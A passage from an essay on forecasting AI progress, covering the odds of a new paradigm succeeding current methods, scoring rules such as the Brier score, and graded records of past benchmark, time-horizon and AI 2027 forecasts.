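A recent result falls short of that standard but is worth following. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, posted on 29 October, in which a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. The study compared the models on one kind of understanding, which LeCun's approach is meant to capture. It doesn't show how well the small model would perform at general mental work, or how fast it would improve with size.

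Forecasters may get little warning of a new paradigm. Byrnes thinks most of the work on brain-like AGI lies in making it "relevant at all", after which progress could be very quick. If he is right, benchmarks would show almost nothing until late. Money and staff moving to an approach would be an earlier sign, but investors also back many ideas that fail.

### If AI finds the successor

A base rate from the past assumes that people do the searching. If AI speeds up the search, a successor's date depends on the present trend. Suppose the chance is 5% for each year of research at the old pace. If AI makes the search 1.7 times as fast, the figure that Lifland and colleagues inferred for AI research, five calendar years contain 8.5 years of searching and the chance is

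1 − 0.95^8.5 ≈ 35%.

If the speed-up starts at 1.7 and grows by 30% a year, the same five years contain about 15 years' worth of searching, and the chance rises to about 55%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much AI speeds up the search for new paradigms in particular.

Byrnes's argument about unexplored subjects implies that AI might not help much in the search for a new paradigm. Some of AI's discoveries count against the strongest version of that argument, such as the faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) that Genewein and colleagues mention. However, a computer can easily check such an algorithm, whereas testing a new learning method may take an expensive training run. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues asked to write research papers had some impressive ideas but abandoned them too early, which would be a serious fault in a search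 for a new paradigm.

AI is most likely to find a successor to present methods if those methods are already doing very well, which is also when a successor is least necessary. Genewein and colleagues point to an opposite effect, that companies may search harder for new methods if scaling hits a ceiling. A forecaster has to judge which effect is stronger instead of treating the trend and the arrival of a successor as unrelated.

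### Combining the trend with a possible successor

Let q be the chance that a successor arrives in time. If the chance of reaching some threshold is a without a successor and b with one, the total is

(1 − q) × a + q × b, or a + q × (b − a).

With a 5% yearly chance and a five-year forecast, q is 0.226. Suppose the present trend alone has a 70% chance of reaching the threshold and a successor would raise that to 90%:

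0.774 × 0.7 + 0.226 × 0.9 ≈ 75%.

For a much harder threshold, the figures might be 10% without a successor and 60% with one:

0.774 × 0.1 + 0.226 × 0.6 ≈ 21%.

The successor adds only about five percentage points to the first forecast, but it more than doubles the second. Uncertainty about paradigms therefore matters most where the present trend would probably fall short, as in a forecast of whether AI will master every remote job. It has little effect on a forecast of next year's programming scores.

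One easy mistake with this formula is to combine the probability of a frequent kind of change with the effects of a rare one. Counting every advance like reasoning models as a new paradigm gives a q of 65%, while imagining one as important as deep learning might give a b of 60%. Using both would raise the harder forecast to 43%, but the two numbers rely on different definitions of "paradigm".

The other mistake is double counting. A trend fitted to several years of data already includes the effect of any paradigm changes during those years. If a forecaster gets 70% by extending such a trend, and thinks the trend allows for new paradigms at the usual rate, then the 70% already accounts for a possible successor. Solving the formula for *a* gives about 64% as the chance without one.

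### From discovery to use

A successor has to be both discovered and ready for use within the forecast period. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer. Alexander argues that most of this delay went into building larger models, and that a company could now give a new method enormous computing power almost at once. That is plausible if the method runs on existing chips. A method that needs new hardware would be delayed until factories could produce it, and one that learns by acting in the physical world would need time to gather experience.

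Companies also have to recognise which method deserves the chips. Alexander himself says they won't risk much on alternatives while language models keep improving. A good idea could therefore go unused for years.

The next table applies different delays to the harder threshold, assuming that nobody has yet discovered the successor. With a two-year delay, for example, only a discovery in the next three years can affect a five-year forecast.

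| Delay | Chance that a successor is ready in time | Total chance of reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 21% |
| 1 year | 19% | 19% |
| 2 years | 14% | 17% |
| 3 years | 10% | 15% |
| 5 years | 0% | 10% |

The new paradigm may already have been discovered. In 2018 the transformer was a year old, and few people saw what it would become. If the chance of such an invention is a steady 5% a year and each takes two years to mature, there is about a 10% chance that one was made in the past two years and is still maturing. Including that possibility brings the 14% back up to 23%. LeCun's design dates from 2022, so it has already had more than two years to mature. A forecaster who applies the full delay is therefore also assuming that none of the existing candidates will work.

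## Scoring past forecasts and updating

Most inputs to such calculations, including the 5% yearly chance of a new paradigm, are judgments. Forecasters can learn how much to trust judgments like these by scoring forecasts that have resolved.

### Scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For numerical forecasts, about a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile of the forecaster's distribution, about a tenth above the 90th, and so on.

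Calibration isn't enough, because someone who answers every question with the long-run average can be calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% always earns 0.25. A forecaster who believes the true probability is q should expect a score of

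q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is lowest when p = q, so the best strategy is to report one's real belief.

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, which are both very poor and fairly similar. The logarithmic score, ln p, where p is the probability given to what happened, separates the groups better (−3.8 and −2.5, where closer to zero is better) because the experts gave the outcome nearly four times as much probability. However, it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens.

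A common rule for numerical ranges is

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range,

where α is the probability the forecaster left outside the range. Cotra's January 2026 range of 15 to 40 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year left 40% outside, so each unit of distance costs 5. Measured in doublings, the range is log₂(40/15), or 1.4, wide. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, lies on the edge of the range and earns a score of 1.4. An outcome of 80 hours would have scored 6.4. A more cautious range of 10 to 80 hours would have scored 3 in both cases.

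### Why AI forecasts are hard to score

Scores vary so much between questions that it takes many questions to tell two forecasters apart. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) used 464 questions to compare language models with people. Even large tournaments can be inconclusive. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

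Forecasts about AI progress offer far fewer questions, and the answers tend to move together. If n questions all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 2022 tournament had four resolved questions on AI performance. With a correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, they would be worth 1.4 independent questions. One better-than-expected language model can make a forecaster wrong on all four.

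Small details of timing and rules can also decide a forecast's grade. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest to forecast benchmark scores. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of contest problems, by 30 June 2022. A result of 50.3% came out that day. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic.

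Models can also reach a threshold in a way the question writer didn't intend. In 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. One of the people involved in the benchmark argued that this shouldn't count, because a program can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand options.

### The record on benchmarks

Steinhardt's contest had a prize pool of $5,000 per question. The table compares the contest's point forecasts for June 2022 with the outcomes. It does the same for the median forecasts for the end of 2025 from AI Digest's survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI graded.

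| Benchmark | Forecast from | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU | 2021 | 57.1% | 68% | 11 points too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | Around the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Around the start of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| FrontierMath | Around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
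| SWE-bench Verified | Around the start of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |

In 2021 the forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, but scores passed that mark in 2022. Lack of effort doesn't explain the miss, because Steinhardt separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, and the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. However, AI did slightly worse than forecast at recognising images altered to fool it.

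In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the outcomes fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. These are good results, though two questions are limited evidence. He also checked his reasons. This matters because a forecaster who is right for the wrong reasons shouldn't expect to repeat the success. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH did happen, but he had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data.

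The 2022 tournament's participants did worse. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the actual outcomes on MATH, MMLU, the reading test QuALITY and the Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. The superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI, since the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons.

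Forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecaster benchmark for forecasting skill came closer. According to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity. Parity falls short of beating the benchmark, but all three dates now look late.

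Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problems in June, which raised scores and may explain part of the forecast's error. The original version had so many faulty answers that a score of 97% might never have been possible.

### AI 2027

The scenario AI 2027, from April 2025, contains dated numerical predictions that can be graded. For each one, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) divides the actual pace of change by the predicted pace. Overall, progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted speed. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. The predicted $500 billion valuation came in October instead of June.

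These grades depend heavily on the grader's choices. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. Real time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, but that graph contained an error, and they grew at 104% of the pace in the underlying model.

The scenario forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project compared this with a best score of 74.5%, which meant AI had made only a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* instead used a score of 82% from late September and called the forecast "remarkably close". That score was about three-quarters of the way from 72% to 85%, but came slightly after the forecast date.

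### Forecasts of the 2026 time horizon

Several people forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, so their forecasts can be compared with one another and with simple trends. The trends in the table start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in late November 2025 and use the three doubling times from METR's version 1.1.

| Forecast | Horizon | Error if the answer is 40 hours |
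|---|---|---|
| Poll of METR staff, late 2025 | About 22 hours (implied median) | 0.9 doublings too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | 0.7 too low |
| Cotra, by early March | Over 100 hours | At least 1.3 too high |
| Trend since 2019 | 22 hours | 0.9 too low |
| Trend since 2023 | 43 hours | 0.1 too high |
| Trend since 2024 | 117 hours | 1.5 too high |

The METR staff poll had only 10 to 12 respondents per question. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the time horizon would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. It reached 40 hours, so the two forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% to both questions. The forecasts had looked bold at the time, because the record was 2 hours 42 minutes and doubling every seven months would have raised it only to about ten hours by the date the poll asked about.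 Respondents also gave a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report.

Cotra revised her forecast after Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026). She was right that her January median was too low, but judged by METR's November figure, her revised forecast was further off than the original.

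That verdict is provisional because METR's new tasks differ from the old ones and another model may have a longer horizon than GPT-6 Astra. If Claude Fable 5.2's horizon is 64 hours, as its ECI score suggests, the January forecast missed by 1.4 doublings and the revised forecast by at least 0.6.

A forum post from February 2026 predicted that the doubling time would return from about 3.5 months to seven during 2026 or 2027. It argued that progress had sped up because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which had previously used little computing power, and that they could not keep expanding it so fast once it took up a sizable share of their computing. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, but the prediction could still come true in 2027.

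The post also guessed that AI would roughly double the pace of companies' research once horizons reached about six months of work. Lifland and colleagues now infer a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic, with horizons closer to a week. If they are right, the post was more wrong about how much AI speeds up research at a given horizon than about how fast horizons grow.

### Forecasts that were too early

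AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September 2026, and four had failed. The failed predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic: things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

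Careful forecasters have made this kind of error too. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. In AI 2027, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project thinks has not happened. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

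Revenue is the main exception. AI Digest's respondents expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", but it did.

### What the errors have in common

Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores and expected institutions and the public to respond sooner than they did. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, participants in that prize contest also underestimated benchmarks, but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. These errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias across the questions. A forecaster who responds to the benchmark record by moving every date earlier would therefore make some forecasts worse.

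Forecasters don't always underestimate progress, even in capabilities. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared forecasts for 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened about six years later, and concluded that the researchers had been "just right" overall.

Todd traces his own low forecasts to two habits. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by a fixed number of points. At low scores, though, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. On the ECI's logistic curve, these steps are 0.71 and 0.81 in log-odds.

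Individual participants in the 2022 tournament were less accurate on average than simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change. The participants' median forecast was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly or events that rarely happen, which favours such rules.

Extrapolating the trend in time horizons could give a forecast from 22 to 117 hours, depending mostly on which period of past data the forecaster used. The trend since 2023 came closest, but nobody could have known in January that it would.

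Detailed models have too short a track record to be ranked. The AI Futures Model badly missed the speed-up that its builders inferred in November. An older model had forecast a superhuman coder for December 2028, but Lifland had overridden it with a median of 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), he said he was glad he had made that adjustment. By November he expected a system more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027, which makes the model's date look better than his 2030 median.

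### Updating

Before a result arrives, forecasters should write down how each possible outcome would change their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to a doubling time of four months and one of seven months. She estimates that the next measured horizon has a 60% chance of exceeding 30 hours if the doubling time is four months, and a 10% chance if it is seven. A result above 30 hours would multiply the odds of the four-month doubling time by six, raising its probability to 86%. A lower result would reduce it to 31%.

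The two possible updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, must average out to the starting belief. The forecaster gives a high result a 35% probability, and 0.35 × 86% + 0.65 × 31% is about 50%. Someone who would move towards fast progress after a high result but wouldn't change their belief after a low one has made a mistake, and writing the numbers down makes it easy to see. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) applies a version of this to an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

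When the result arrives, the forecaster needs to separate an error in the starting level from an error in the growth rate. In AI Digest's revenue question, the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.75-fold, or 1.40 times as much. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.40 gives a 1.9-fold underestimate, and the old starting figure accounts for almost half of it.

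In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* projected that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by about August 2029. It assumed that the 80% horizon, the length of tasks AI can do with that reliability, would double every 170 days. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 25 minutes to about 2.7 hours by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 80% horizon is about 7 hours, 1.4 doublings above the projection.

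If that was a one-off jump and the old growth rate still holds, the date moves to January 2029. If horizons now double every 3.6 months, it moves to April 2028. A forecaster can't tell which is right from one surprising result. After a one-off jump, later models should stay about 1.4 doublings above the old line, while a change in the growth rate would widen the gap with each release. Until later models show which pattern holds, a forecaster can give some weight to both.

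A noisy result should also move a forecast less than a precise one. Opus 4.6's score had too wide an interval to justify Cotra's revision on its own, but she had other reasons, including that AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler.

Forecasters should score an old forecast with its original measure before adopting a better one. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress from about 65% to 70–90% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. It had also removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had missed by a wide margin. There may be good reasons to drop old questions, but without a score for the original set, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from faster progress.

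The same applies to changes in the target. In April, Kokotajlo brought forward his forecast date for the Automated Coder. He listed his lower time-horizon requirement separately from the new data, so readers can work out that the lower requirement accounted for about a third of the change.
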